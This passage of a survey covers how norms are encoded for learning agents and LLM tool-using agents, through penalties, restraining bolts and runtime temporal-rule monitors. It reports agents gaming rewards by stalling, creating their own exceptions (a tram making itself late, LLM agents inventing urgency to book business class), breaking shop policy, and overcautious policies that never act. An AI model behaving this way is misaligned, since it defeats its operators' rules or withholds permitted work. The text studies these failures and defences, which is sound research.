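Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan accept that this method, unlike plain maximization of the satisfaction probability, can handle norms, but note that Kasenberg and Scheutz do not mention contrary-to-duty obligations or permissions. The method seems able to represent gentle murder. If "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" are separate norms, the penalty for a gentle killing is the weight of the first, while the penalty for a brutal killing is the weight of both. The penalties therefore rank gentle killing above brutal killing, which the two formulas did not.

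### Where these methods stand

Some later work does not require a known model. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) trains a robot with unknown dynamics to minimize the expected cost of violation when its task is infeasible, meaning that every policy satisfies the task with probability zero.

In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) describe a program that plans an agent's next few steps after the trained agent breaks a norm. Using a model of the environment, the program minimizes further violations in the worst case, and among equally good plans it chooses the one closest to what the agent has learned. Because it counts only future violations, it would send the delivery robot down the long branch. In their example of an agent that must not tread on a frog,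 planning only two steps ahead protects the frog but may prevent the agent from ever reaching its target.

Another approach replaces LTL's two truth values with a degree of violation. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues object in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) that minimum-violation planners based on LTL rely on measures of violation that are "not inherent to the logic itself". They use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles quantities such as distance and speed and has a built-in measure of how far a run is from satisfying a formula. They also rank the rules, so that a lower-ranked rule matters only when two routes do equally well on all higher-ranked ones. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The best route leaves the lane to pass the vehicle and then returns, and staying outside the lane is worse even if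 the route makes similar progress.

Under the standard built-in measure, the value of "always φ" depends only on the worst moment of the run, so ten equally deep entries into a forbidden area count the same as one. Halder and colleagues propose a new measure that combines violations in space and time, but people still have to choose the measure and rank the rules.

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), Waldner, Kantaros, Governatori and colleagues combined deontic logic with a motion planner. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre cell was normally forbidden. The planner discarded any move that it predicted would put the cube in an illegal position. If the cube ended up in the centre anyway, a contrary-to-duty rule made the nearest legal cell the new goal.

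With these rules, the robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, almost six times as often as without them. Adding a safety margin for perception errors raised the figure to 88.7%. The robot still broke the law in about one run in nine, but it had a rule for what to do next.

Waldner and colleagues also found that a single law can have several reasonable translations into planning constraints. A ban on entering a cell might apply to the centre of the cube or to its whole footprint, and the planner might check it at intervals or along the entire path. The compliance rate varied drastically with the choice. An engineer who writes G ¬*danger* makes the same choice when deciding which states to label *danger*.

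## Do penalties for violations supply what the formula lacks?

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave each norm a weight so that their vacuum-cleaning robot could compare one violation with another, but they also had to give it the probability of every outcome. A *restraining bolt* attaches penalties to temporal formulas for an agent that doesn't know these probabilities and learns by trial and error. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient.

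### Paying for obedience

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, define the bolt as a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. The agent keeps its ordinary rewards, and the bolt adds to them:

1. A program translates each formula into an automaton.
2. After every step, the agent receives a formula's reward if the run so far satisfies that formula.
3. The agent sees which state each automaton is in, as it does in a product MDP.

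The agent does not need to perceive the facts the formulas describe. In one experiment, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party. It could not recognise people or remember whom it had served, so it learned from its ordinary reward only to bring something to somebody. The bolt added a reward for serving each of two guests exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors, and the robot learned to do this in about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues aim for conformity only "as much as possible", because a formula may require something the agent cannot do.

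The robot eventually finishes serving every guest, and the researchers ended each episode when it did. But a run satisfies a norm such as "never cut wood from a tree" from the first state until somebody cuts wood. A bolt with this formula therefore rewards the agent at every step until somebody breaks the norm, and the agent can collect more reward by making the episode last longer.

### The merchant who stalls

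In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues worked out an example in which no reward gives the right result. The merchant from their earlier game stands in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for extracting a unit of ore or wood and 100 for each unit it unloads at the market. The norm is G(*at tree* → ¬*extract*), and the bolt pays *r* points for each step without a violation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that is *t* steps away counts for 0.9^t of its value. The merchant has three options:

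- *Obey.* It fights its way out, takes the ore, leaves the tree alone and goes to the market. This is worth 50 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 75.37, plus *r* at each of ten steps.
- *Cut.* It does the same but also takes wood. This is worth 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.9⁴ + 200 × 0.9¹⁰ = 143.04, plus *r* at each of ten steps except the one at which it cuts.
- *Stall.* It stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts its injuries end the game and cost it 50 points. This is worth −50 × 0.9¹⁵ = −10.29, plus *r* at each of fifteen steps.

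Obeying beats cutting if the lost payment, 0.9⁴*r*, is worth more than the wood, which requires *r* > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14. Obeying beats stalling if the five extra payments, (0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + 0.9¹² + 0.9¹³ + 0.9¹⁴)*r*, are worth less than the 85.66 points the merchant gives up by stalling. That requires *r* < 59.99, so no value of *r* meets both conditions.

If the bolt instead gives no reward for compliance and subtracts *r* when the merchant cuts wood, obeying is worth 75.37, cutting 143.04 − 0.9⁴*r*, and stalling −10.29. The first condition is still *r* > 103.14, but the second no longer applies, because obeying beats stalling by 85.66 points whatever *r* is. Obeying is therefore the best of the three for any penalty above 103.14.

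| Bolt | *r* | Obey | Cut | Stall | Merchant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 50 | 401.0 | 435.9 | 386.8 | cut |
| reward | 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | 863.2 | stall |
| penalty | 50 | 75.4 | 110.2 | −10.3 | cut |
| penalty | 110 | 75.4 | 70.9 | −10.3 | obey |

The calculation for rewards favours its conclusion by assuming that the merchant can collect payments again right after cutting the tree. Under the original definition, however, G(*at tree* → ¬*extract*) stays false from then on, so the merchant loses all the remaining payments. Obeying then beats cutting once *r* exceeds 22.01, and any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 works. If the merchant can stall for ever without injury, the upper limit drops to 21.62, so again no reward works.

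A bolt can also give a single reward at the end of the episode, as De Giacomo and colleagues allow. A reward of 200 would make this merchant obey, and stalling would only delay the reward. But a single reward brings back the problem of the trap state. Once the merchant has cut one tree, it has lost the reward for good, and the bolt gives it no reason to spare the rest. To discourage a second violation, the bolt has to keep giving rewards after the first, and those repeated rewards make stalling attractive. Penalties discourage further violations without making stalling attractive.

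### Later violations and secondary duties

Neufeld and colleagues call their version a *normative restraining bolt*, a set of violation specifications, each with a penalty, in the spirit of Anderson's reduction of obligation to sanctions. The specification for O(p|q) is F(q ∧ ¬p). Deadlines are no harder to express. The duty to reach the market before sunset becomes F(*at home* ∧ (¬*at market* U *sundown*)). With a penalty of 50, the merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrive in time. The normative supervisor could not handle such duties.

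A penalty alone does not remove the trap, so Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. The delivery robot example illustrates the effect of this reset: the long branch takes 14 moves and crosses one forbidden cell, while the short branch takes 11 moves and crosses ten. The penalty for F *danger* is *p*, and we ignore discounting.

| What the robot does | No penalty | Penalty, no reset | Penalty with reset |
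|---|---|---|---|
| stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| takes the long branch | 6 | 6 − 14*p* | 6 − *p* |
| takes the short branch | 9 | 9 − 11*p* | 9 − 10*p* |

Without a reset, the robot incurs the penalty *p* on every move after it first enters a forbidden cell, including moves through ordinary cells. It never prefers the long branch, because the short one ends the penalties sooner. With the reset, the robot takes the short branch if the penalty is below 1/3, takes the long branch if it is between 1/3 and 6, and stays at home if it is above 6.

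Secondary duties get their own entries. The "pacifist" bolt has two:

- F *at danger*, with a penalty of 5
- F(*at danger* ∧ *attack* ∧ ¬*unload*), with a penalty of 120

A merchant that avoids a dangerous area loses nothing. One that enters and hands over its goods loses 5, and one that enters and fights loses 125. The duty to hand over the goods was redundant in the formula for full compliance, but it has an effect here because a merchant that has incurred the first penalty can still avoid the second by handing over its goods. *Unload* is now an action label, so the formula no longer has to describe the action by its effects.

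After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and went around the second, although it would have found more resources there. In the 2022 study, only the normative supervisor had produced this route. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset the merchant would have entered the second area as well. However, they designed the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market. The experiment therefore does not show whether it would have left home without this requirement, which was half of the difficulty in 2022.

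A penalty has to outweigh the temptation to break the rule, so its size does not measure how serious the violation is. Few pacifists would consider fighting back 24 times as bad as entering a dangerous area. The penalty for fighting back is larger because a merchant that complies has to give up goods it could have sold. A trivial rule needs a larger penalty than a grave one if breaking it is more tempting.

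### Exceptions as refunds

For exceptions, Neufeld and colleagues use a reward equal to the penalty. Their "environmentally friendly" bolt forbids cutting trees but lets a merchant with no wood cut one:

- F(*at tree* ∧ *extract*), with a penalty of 100
- F(*at tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ ¬*has wood*), with a reward of 100

A merchant that cuts a tree when it has no wood satisfies both formulas, and the two amounts cancel. A merchant that cuts a tree when it already has wood satisfies only the first formula and loses 100. A merchant that leaves the tree alone gains and loses nothing, so an unused permission correctly has no effect on the total. In the experiment, the merchant extracted wood exactly once.

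A single entry, F(*at tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ *has wood*), with a penalty of 100 gives the same totals. The refund is therefore another way to turn an exception into a condition. Its advantage is convenience, because an engineer can add a permission without rewriting the prohibition, which was impossible with a single LTL constraint.

### Which part is logic?

| What the norm requires | What LTLf supplies | What comes from outside the formula |
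|---|---|---|
| recognising a violation | the violation specification | labels for states and actions |
| a reason to avoid it | nothing | the minus sign |
| continuing after a violation | nothing | the reset |
| ranking a repaired wrong above an unrepaired one | a separate specification for the secondary duty | the sum of the penalties |
| making an exception | the circumstances of the exception | a reward of the same size as the penalty |
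| settling a conflict between norms | nothing | the relative size of the penalties |

The formula F *at danger* describes an event, and the penalty of 5 gives the merchant a reason to avoid it. If an engineer replaced the penalty with a reward of 5, the formula would have the same truth conditions, but the merchant would have a reason to seek out bandits.

LTLf can describe a missed deadline precisely, and its automaton tracks whatever facts about the past the description needs. The critics never denied that temporal logic can describe events. The restraining bolt works because it uses LTLf only to describe them, and uses numerical rewards and penalties to rank behaviours and guide the agent.

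### A guarantee about violation counts

The 2024 penalties came from trial and error and did not guarantee that an agent would minimize its violations. The ordered version that Neufeld and colleagues published in 2025 treats each norm as a separate objective. They call a policy *maximally compliant* if it does as well as possible on every norm at once, and they prove that such a policy minimizes the expected discounted number of violations of each norm.

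The proof that such a policy exists assumes that every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, each considered on its own. This assumption fails when a robot must reach the market by a deadline and stay out of forbidden cells, but the only road leads through one. For such cases, the authors rank the norms and satisfy the higher-ranked ones first.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the result as minimizing norm violations over time. This leaves out the discount, which makes later violations count less. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now count as about 0.70 in total. The guarantee applies to this discounted count, which a policy can lower by committing more violations later.

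Designers also do not always want the fewest violations. The delivery robot minimizes its violations by staying at home. In the 2025 experiments, a merchant whose only norm was to avoid dangerous areas circled near its home until time ran out. In both cases the intended route includes one violation, so a policy guaranteed to minimize violations does not take it.

### Pac-Man with six sets of norms

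The merchant's world is small enough for the agent to keep a table with a value for every action in every state. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaced the table with neural networks and tested the penalties in Pac-Man. The maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, which make the ghosts edible for a while. Pac-Man gets 10 points per food pellet, 200 per ghost eaten and 500 for winning, and loses 1 per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts per game.

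The six sets of norms combine four rules:

- Do not eat ghosts.
- You may eat the blue ghost.
- Eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- If you eat a ghost, stop for one turn.

The first and third rules conflict, and the third takes priority. The fourth is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms. DQN estimates the long-run value of each action, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. To choose the penalties, they tried 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms and scored the resulting behaviour, weighting compliance with each norm ten times as heavily as compliance with the norm ranked just below it. They then trained 20 agents per setting and ran each for 10,000 games.

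| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | (3.71 eaten, none forbidden) | – | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| none | PPO | (3.64 eaten, none forbidden) | – | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93.1% | 869 |
| no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89.2% | 839 |
| no ghosts except blue | DQN | 0.053 | – | 89.9% | 1,214 |
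| no ghosts except blue | PPO | 0.024 | – | 87.7% | 963 |
| no ghosts, but one by the deadline | DQN | 0.093 | 40.6% | 18.1% | 44 |
| no ghosts, but one by the deadline | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% | 909 |
| the same, with a stop after eating | DQN | 0.86 | 11.9% | 77.4% | 856 |
| the same, with a stop after eating | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90.0% | 1,030 |

With DQN, the plain ban cut the number of ghosts eaten per game from 3.71 to 0.009. The score fell by 621 points, but 3.70 ghosts are worth 740 points, so the agent made up part of the loss elsewhere, mainly by winning more often.

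The PPO agent handled the conflict as intended. Pac-Man has to eat one ghost to meet the deadline, and it ate 1.03 per game, with more than one in only 5.6% of games. When it also had a duty to stop after eating, the PPO agent missed that duty 0.003 times per game while eating 1.10 ghosts, and the DQN agent never missed it. An agent that has broken one norm can evidently learn to keep the next, which it had no reason to do under a single formula for full compliance.

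DQN won only 18% of games on the conflict without the stop. The researchers had chosen its penalties using PPO and then reused them for DQN. The failure may therefore come from the penalties, the algorithm or both, but it shows that the same penalties can affect learners differently. With permission to eat the blue ghost, which lets Pac-Man meet the deadline without breaking the ban, DQN again won 89% of games.

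Agents that learned from images of the game instead of prepared features also obeyed the plain ban, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game. With the deadline alone, they won only 65% of games on average, and with the conflicting norms, training failed. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delayed penalty, since an agent that passes up a ghost is penalized only when its score reaches 100.

On the two sets of norms without a deadline, the bolts mostly did better than two planning-based methods, one of them Adam and Eiter's. Under the plain ban, the planning-based methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. Unlike the bolts, those methods also need a model of the game.

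### When a violation is worth its price

An agent that maximizes its total reward will break a norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. In the merchant's case the limit is 103.14, which is the value, at the moment of cutting, of receiving 50 points now and 100 points six steps later for the wood. A penalty of 110 is enough to prevent cutting at that price. If the market starts paying 200 per unit, the limit rises to 156.29, and a merchant trained afresh with the same penalty will cut the tree.

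The obvious solution is to set the penalty far above any likely gain. In Pac-Man, the search produced a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost worth 200 points. With a penalty that large, the remaining violations seem unlikely to have been deliberate trades for points, and imperfect learning or bad luck in the maze is a better explanation.

Very high penalties cause problems when an agent cannot rule out a violation. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves the garage. The effect was milder in their Pac-Man data, where making the ranking stricter slightly improved compliance with the top norm but made compliance with the lower one much worse. They conclude that some margin for error is necessary.

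A designer therefore has to choose a penalty high enough to deter profitable violations but low enough that the agent still acts. For the delivery robot, that range runs from 1/3 to 6. The norm "stay out of forbidden cells" does not determine where in this range the penalty should lie, or whether the robot should leave home. Legal systems face the same problem with fines, and they also set the amount separately from the prohibition. Neither the bolt nor the formula for weak compliance can represent the difference between a fine and a fee of the same amount.

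### Is a refund a permission?

The refund produces the right totals as long as there is only one prohibition with one exception. Suppose a firm loses 100 points for collecting personal information. A court order refunds the 100, and so does the consent of the person concerned. A firm with both satisfies both exception formulas, receives 200 and ends up 100 points ahead, so the two permissions together give it an incentive to collect the information. The engineer can prevent this by making the second refund conditional on the absence of a court order, but then each new exception has to take account of the earlier ones, which makes the method much less convenient.

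A permission is harder to represent with rewards when there is no prohibition for it to cancel. If the rules of a house explicitly allow cats and nothing forbids them, a positive reward for keeping a cat would encourage tenants to get one, and a reward of zero would have the same effect as no rule. Neufeld and colleagues avoid the problem by admitting permissions only as exceptions. The method is sound within that limit, but it does not represent strong permission in general. It also can't express Section 3 of the Privacy Act. The conditions in a bolt are formulas about facts, so no entry can have the form "if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information".

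The Pac-Man results also show a practical difference. With permission to eat the blue ghost, DQN ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, but PPO ate only 0.73, down from 1.82 without any norms. The researchers suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. If so, eating a blue ghost carried the risk of a penalty for eating the orange one, and PPO passed up most of the blue ghosts it was allowed to eat. Its score was 251 points below DQN's, about the value of those ghosts. Passing them up breaks no norm, so PPO does better than DQN on a count of violations (0.024 against 0.053), but worse if the permission was meant to protect a real option.

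### Agents that create their own exceptions

Suppose a tram must not exceed the speed limit unless it is late. It earns 10 points if it leaves on time, and 14 if it waits for more passengers and then speeds. It loses 50 points for speeding but gets them back if it is late. The tram therefore scores highest by waiting until it is late and then speeding, which it does on every trip without a net penalty.

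Alcaraz, whose thesis contains the tram example without these numbers, calls this *norm avoidance*. An agent "defeats" a norm by bringing about an exception and then does what the norm would otherwise have forbidden. People do this too. The thesis mentions reports that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to get around the restrictions on going out. An earlier paper, *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025), described the problem and compared several remedies.

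Not every use of an exception is avoidance. If an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route, a car may use the pavement. Alcaraz excuses an agent in two kinds of case:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another goal by fully compliant means, and could not have reached that goal otherwise.

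The printed definition requires both conditions. But Alcaraz counts driving on the pavement as correct when the road is blocked, a case that meets only the first condition, so one condition must be enough.

The remedy is to have the agent learn more than one kind of value. Besides its expected reward, it estimates how likely each action is to defeat a norm. The agent counts as responsible for a defeat if another available action would have made that defeat less likely. It chooses actions by a strict ranking in which it first minimizes violations, then departures from norms it has defeated, and maximizes reward only later. The most elaborate version also considers which goals the agent can reach and whether it defeated a norm on the way to a legitimate goal.

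Alcaraz tested this on six small cases, including the blocked road, the tram and an electricity network. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in one case, and the three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and all six. The cases are deterministic, have only a handful of states each, and were designed by Alcaraz along with the remedy. They therefore show that the distinctions can be computed, but not that the method works on a larger scale. The method also does not cover agents that defeat norms for one another.

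Norm avoidance also occurs without penalties and outside temporal logic. Under the formula G((*red* ∧ ¬*on call*) → *stop*), an ambulance crew can avoid the duty to stop by declaring itself on call. Alcaraz's Pac-Man example, in which the agent may eat an orange ghost only when standing next to it, comes from work with the normative supervisor and its deontic logic. In both cases the exception depends on a fact that the agent can bring about. A penalty makes avoidance worse in one respect, because a learning agent searches for the way to avoid the penalty that loses the least reward, and that is often to obtain a refund.

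## When is a plain temporal constraint enough?

A penalty lets an agent break a rule whenever it gains enough by doing so, but some rules should hold whatever the gain. For example, an online shop's customer service agent should never give a customer's address to a stranger, however much time that would save. For such rules, the designer doesn't need to rank violations. The designer only needs a formula that separates the runs that contain a violation from those that don't, which LTL formulas do well.

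The best reason to prefer such a formula to a richer rule is that a program can enforce it. A policy in plain English can contain every permission, exception and remedy that LTL lacks, but an agent given the policy may still break it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a shop's policy to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the strongest language models, and had a simulated customer ask for things the policy forbids. The model followed the policy in 4 of 17 conversations. When a program checked each of the model's actions against temporal rules before carrying it out, the model followed the policy in all 17.

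According to the survey in the Journal of Applied Logics, the more a language for norms can express, the more computation it takes to verify a system against norms written in it.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

A metro operator can install barriers that open only for passengers with a ticket, or let everyone through and fine those whom an inspector catches without one. The barriers are a case of regimentation, since they make violations impossible. Alechina and colleagues contrast this with *enforcement*, which, like the fines, leaves violations possible but attaches a sanction to them. (Other authors use "enforcement" for both.)

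Designers can regiment a norm from inside, by building it into the agent's decision-making, or from outside, by ignoring forbidden actions or undoing their effects. The outside method works only if the system controls the effects of actions. According to the survey in the Journal of Applied Logics, regimentation takes away much of an agent's autonomy. Sanctions leave agents more freedom, but somebody has to observe the violation, just as someone has to measure a car's speed before issuing a speeding fine. In these terms, a shield regiments a norm, while a restraining bolt sanctions its violation.

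Temporal formulas suit regimentation because they already specify which runs to remove. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) examines when a system can remove these runs during execution. It defines a *guard* as a function that takes the run so far and returns the states that may come next. Ideally, a guard blocks every violating run, allows every compliant one, and always leaves at least one next state.

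Suppose a robot starts in a room with two exits. One leads to a safe hall, and the other leads to a passage of three rooms where the robot cannot turn round and the last room is forbidden. The formula is G ¬*forbidden*. The first two rooms of the passage are harmless in themselves, but the guard has to stop the robot at the entrance because the robot has no compliant way to continue once inside. The guard must therefore either look three steps ahead or use a precomputed list of prohibited states.

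Alechina and colleagues show that, with enough lookahead, a guard can enforce any norm whose violation always occurs at a definite moment, without blocking compliant runs. This is little help if the system has no compliant run, because their definition then counts any guard that always leaves a next state as enforcing the norm.

A duty without a deadline is harder to regiment. For example, suppose the duty is "the robot eventually leaves the room". A guard that forces the robot to leave at some point blocks compliant runs in which it leaves later, and a guard that never forces it to leave lets it stay forever, so no guard admits exactly the compliant runs. If the robot must leave within ten steps, a guard can let it wait for nine and then make it leave.

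### Four conditions

Whether LTL's missing features matter depends on the rule and on the agent's surroundings. They do no harm under four conditions:

- The agent can always keep the constraint, so nobody has to choose between violations.
- The exceptions are few and known beforehand, so an engineer can write them into the formula as conditions.
- A breach ends the episode, so it doesn't matter that the formula gives no guidance afterwards.
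- No rule depends on whether something is permitted, so the formula needs no counterpart to "permitted".

The rule "show no order details until the customer has identified themselves" can meet all four conditions. In LTL it is ¬*show* W *identified*, where W is the weak until, so the formula is also true if the customer never identifies themselves and never sees any details. The labels *show* and *identified* both record plain facts. The agent can always keep the rule by showing nothing. Suppose also that the shop makes no exceptions, and that its software closes the chat if details are shown too early. Staff then deal with the leak, which the agent could not have undone.

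Suppose that in some chats the agent owes the customer a refund, which it must pay before the chat ends but not before a manager approves it. The formula is F *refund* ∧ (¬*refund* W *approved*). If no manager answers, the agent cannot satisfy the formula, however the chat ends. The agent ought to tell the customer to expect an email, but under the formula that is no better than paying without approval.

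The rule "Show order details only to the customer who placed the order" has more exceptions than its author is likely to think of. An agent that obeys the formula would turn away a widow who needs to close her husband's account, or a carer with power of attorney.

"Refund an order at most once" becomes G(*refund* → ¬X F *refund*). An agent that refunds an order twice by mistake may still be talking to the customer, and it ought to reverse the second payment and explain what happened. But the second refund makes the formula false, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make it true.

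Finally, the rule "offer a replacement only to customers who may return the item" depends on a permission. As long as the shop accepts returns for 30 days, an engineer can write the rule as G(*replace* → *within 30 days*). If the shop later accepts faulty items for two years, customers with faulty items should become eligible for replacements over the same period. The formula will exclude them after 30 days until someone notices that it depends on the return policy and updates it.

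### Rules for agents that call tools

Recent work applies temporal rules to language-model agents that call tools. The model writes a structured request, such as "refund this order to that card", and other software executes it. The calls and their results form a run. A program between the model and the tools can stop a call before it takes effect, so the designer has the control that regimentation requires.

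In Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, rules can require that one tool call come before or after another, that two calls occur in sequence, or that some or all calls to a tool satisfy a condition. Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, earlier results, and the shop's current records. For instance, before the agent looks up an order, it must have successfully identified the customer who owns it.

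*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses LTLf with a fixed vocabulary of tests, such as which tool the agent is calling and how often it has called it. Each rule pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet when the assumption holds. For example, a rule might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit.

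*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines LTLf with separate conditions on the arguments of calls, and illustrates this with a company's travel manual. The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 km, may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left, and must complete the booking. *MENTOR* tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not count for a booking to Montreal.

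All three systems reject a forbidden call before it runs. Agent-C has the model generate another call. ContrAgent blocks the call, redirects it to a safe alternative or refers it to a human, and sends the model an explanation. MENTOR returns the relevant section of the manual and suggests what to do first. MENTOR also rejects a call that would make a later violation unavoidable, just as the guard had to stop the robot at the entrance to the passage.

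Engineers write exceptions into the rules as conditions. Under the shop's policy, refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, and Agent-C's rule joins the two cases with "or", though the printed condition checks only for a gift card, not whether it already exists. MENTOR's rule for business class has the form "if the class is business, then business is allowed". "Business is allowed" is true when both an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat have been established during the run.

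### What the tests found

| System and model | What the figure measures | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | shop tasks completed without breaking policy | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the same | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | permitted tasks completed | 91% | 90% |
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | forbidden tasks blocked | 32% | 98% |
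| MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini | shop tasks that succeed in all five attempts | 21% | 40% |
| MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini | airline tasks that succeed in all five attempts | 34% | 61% |

Agent-C kept every model to the policy in every test, as expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that the system never passes a call that breaks its rules. The more informative result is that agents completed more tasks within the policy, so the rules did not simply stop them from working. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds. The same model completed 37.4% of the shop tasks under *AgentSpec* (2025), an earlier language whose rules pair a triggering event and a condition with a response, such as asking the user to confirm.

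ContrAgent's results support using formulas over richer text. When Xiao and colleagues put the procedure into the model's prompt instead, the agent blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. A second language model that judged every call blocked 98% but let the agent complete only 24%. The prompted agent did worst on long procedures, completing 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every length.

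MENTOR improved every agent tested, but even with it, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one of five attempts on most shop tasks. Anand and colleagues attribute the weaker results of rival systems partly to a lack of guidance, since agents kept repeating blocked calls. All these tests used small or older models, so they don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain.

### Where the conditions hold

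An agent can always keep a rule such as "no refund before approval", because it can refrain from issuing the refund. It cannot always fulfil a duty, and the three systems handle unfulfilled duties differently. If a model stops before making a required call, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, and its proof of compliance covers only sessions without that mark. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end and records a failure if it does not act. It also checks in advance whether the rules contradict one another, but this check cannot show that no manager will be available. MENTOR does not let the agent finish until it has made the booking or reached a limit on the number of calls. If every train and every permitted flight is full, the agent should report back to the traveller, but the printed rule would require it to keep trying.

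Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning face the same difficulty. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods cannot recognise when a subgoal is unreachable and the agent should look for an alternative. Their agents did substantially better on LTL formulas not seen in training. But looking for an alternative helps only if the formula contains one, as "take the train or fly" does.

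Exceptions are easy to handle in the benchmarks because each benchmark comes with a written policy that specifies which ones count. Generic rules, written for no particular workplace, may raise many false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests first-order temporal rules on recorded benchmark runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites that test as finding that generic obligations were triggered on 29.3% of benign runs. Presumably some of those runs fell under exceptions that a local policy would have included.

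Agents can also exploit known exceptions. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class, much like the tram that made itself late so that it could speed. MENTOR counters this by using a separate language model to determine urgency from the traveller's request before the agent makes its first call.

All three systems stop a forbidden call before it executes, so the call never becomes part of the run and the agent continues from a compliant state. The trap state is therefore harmless as long as the rules and labels are right. If a violation did get into Agent-C's record, every later call would fail Agent-C's test, because no continuation could satisfy the rules.

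Ending the episode is not a safe substitute for preventing a violation. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared two responses to a forbidden call. One blocked the call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. The other ended the run after three violations of the same rule. They scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Warnings raised the average score of five of the seven models. Ending the run gave three models their lowest score of any setting, because they could no longer recover. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without intervention, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 when violations ended the run. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm. The condition that a breach ends the episode should therefore mean that the agent has nothing useful left to do, not just that the software shuts it down.

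Without a ranking, trivial violations can also obscure serious ones when engineers use the rules to score finished runs. Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent to recorded customer service conversations in which Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks four times out of four, but never without breaking a rule in at least one of the four runs. Between 97% and 99% of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, a violation few shops would consider as bad as an unauthorised refund.

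ContrAgent and MENTOR treat permissions only as facts, and neither derives one permission from another. ContrAgent can test whether the caller holds a particular permission, but another system has to supply the answer. In MENTOR, an engineer could use "business is allowed" in a second rule, such as one about airport lounges, and a change to its definition would then affect both rules. But someone still has to define it in terms of facts.

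A language model can now write the formulas instead of a person. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules for the shop from the policy text, and an agent did as well under those rules as under the handwritten ones. For MENTOR, Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals, a second instance of the model wrote test runs, and a program reported where the formulas and the test runs disagreed. If a policy changes, the shop can have the model translate it again, so it matters less that the old formula doesn't record why it forbids what it does. Anand and colleagues caution that agreement on the test runs does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models for the translation.
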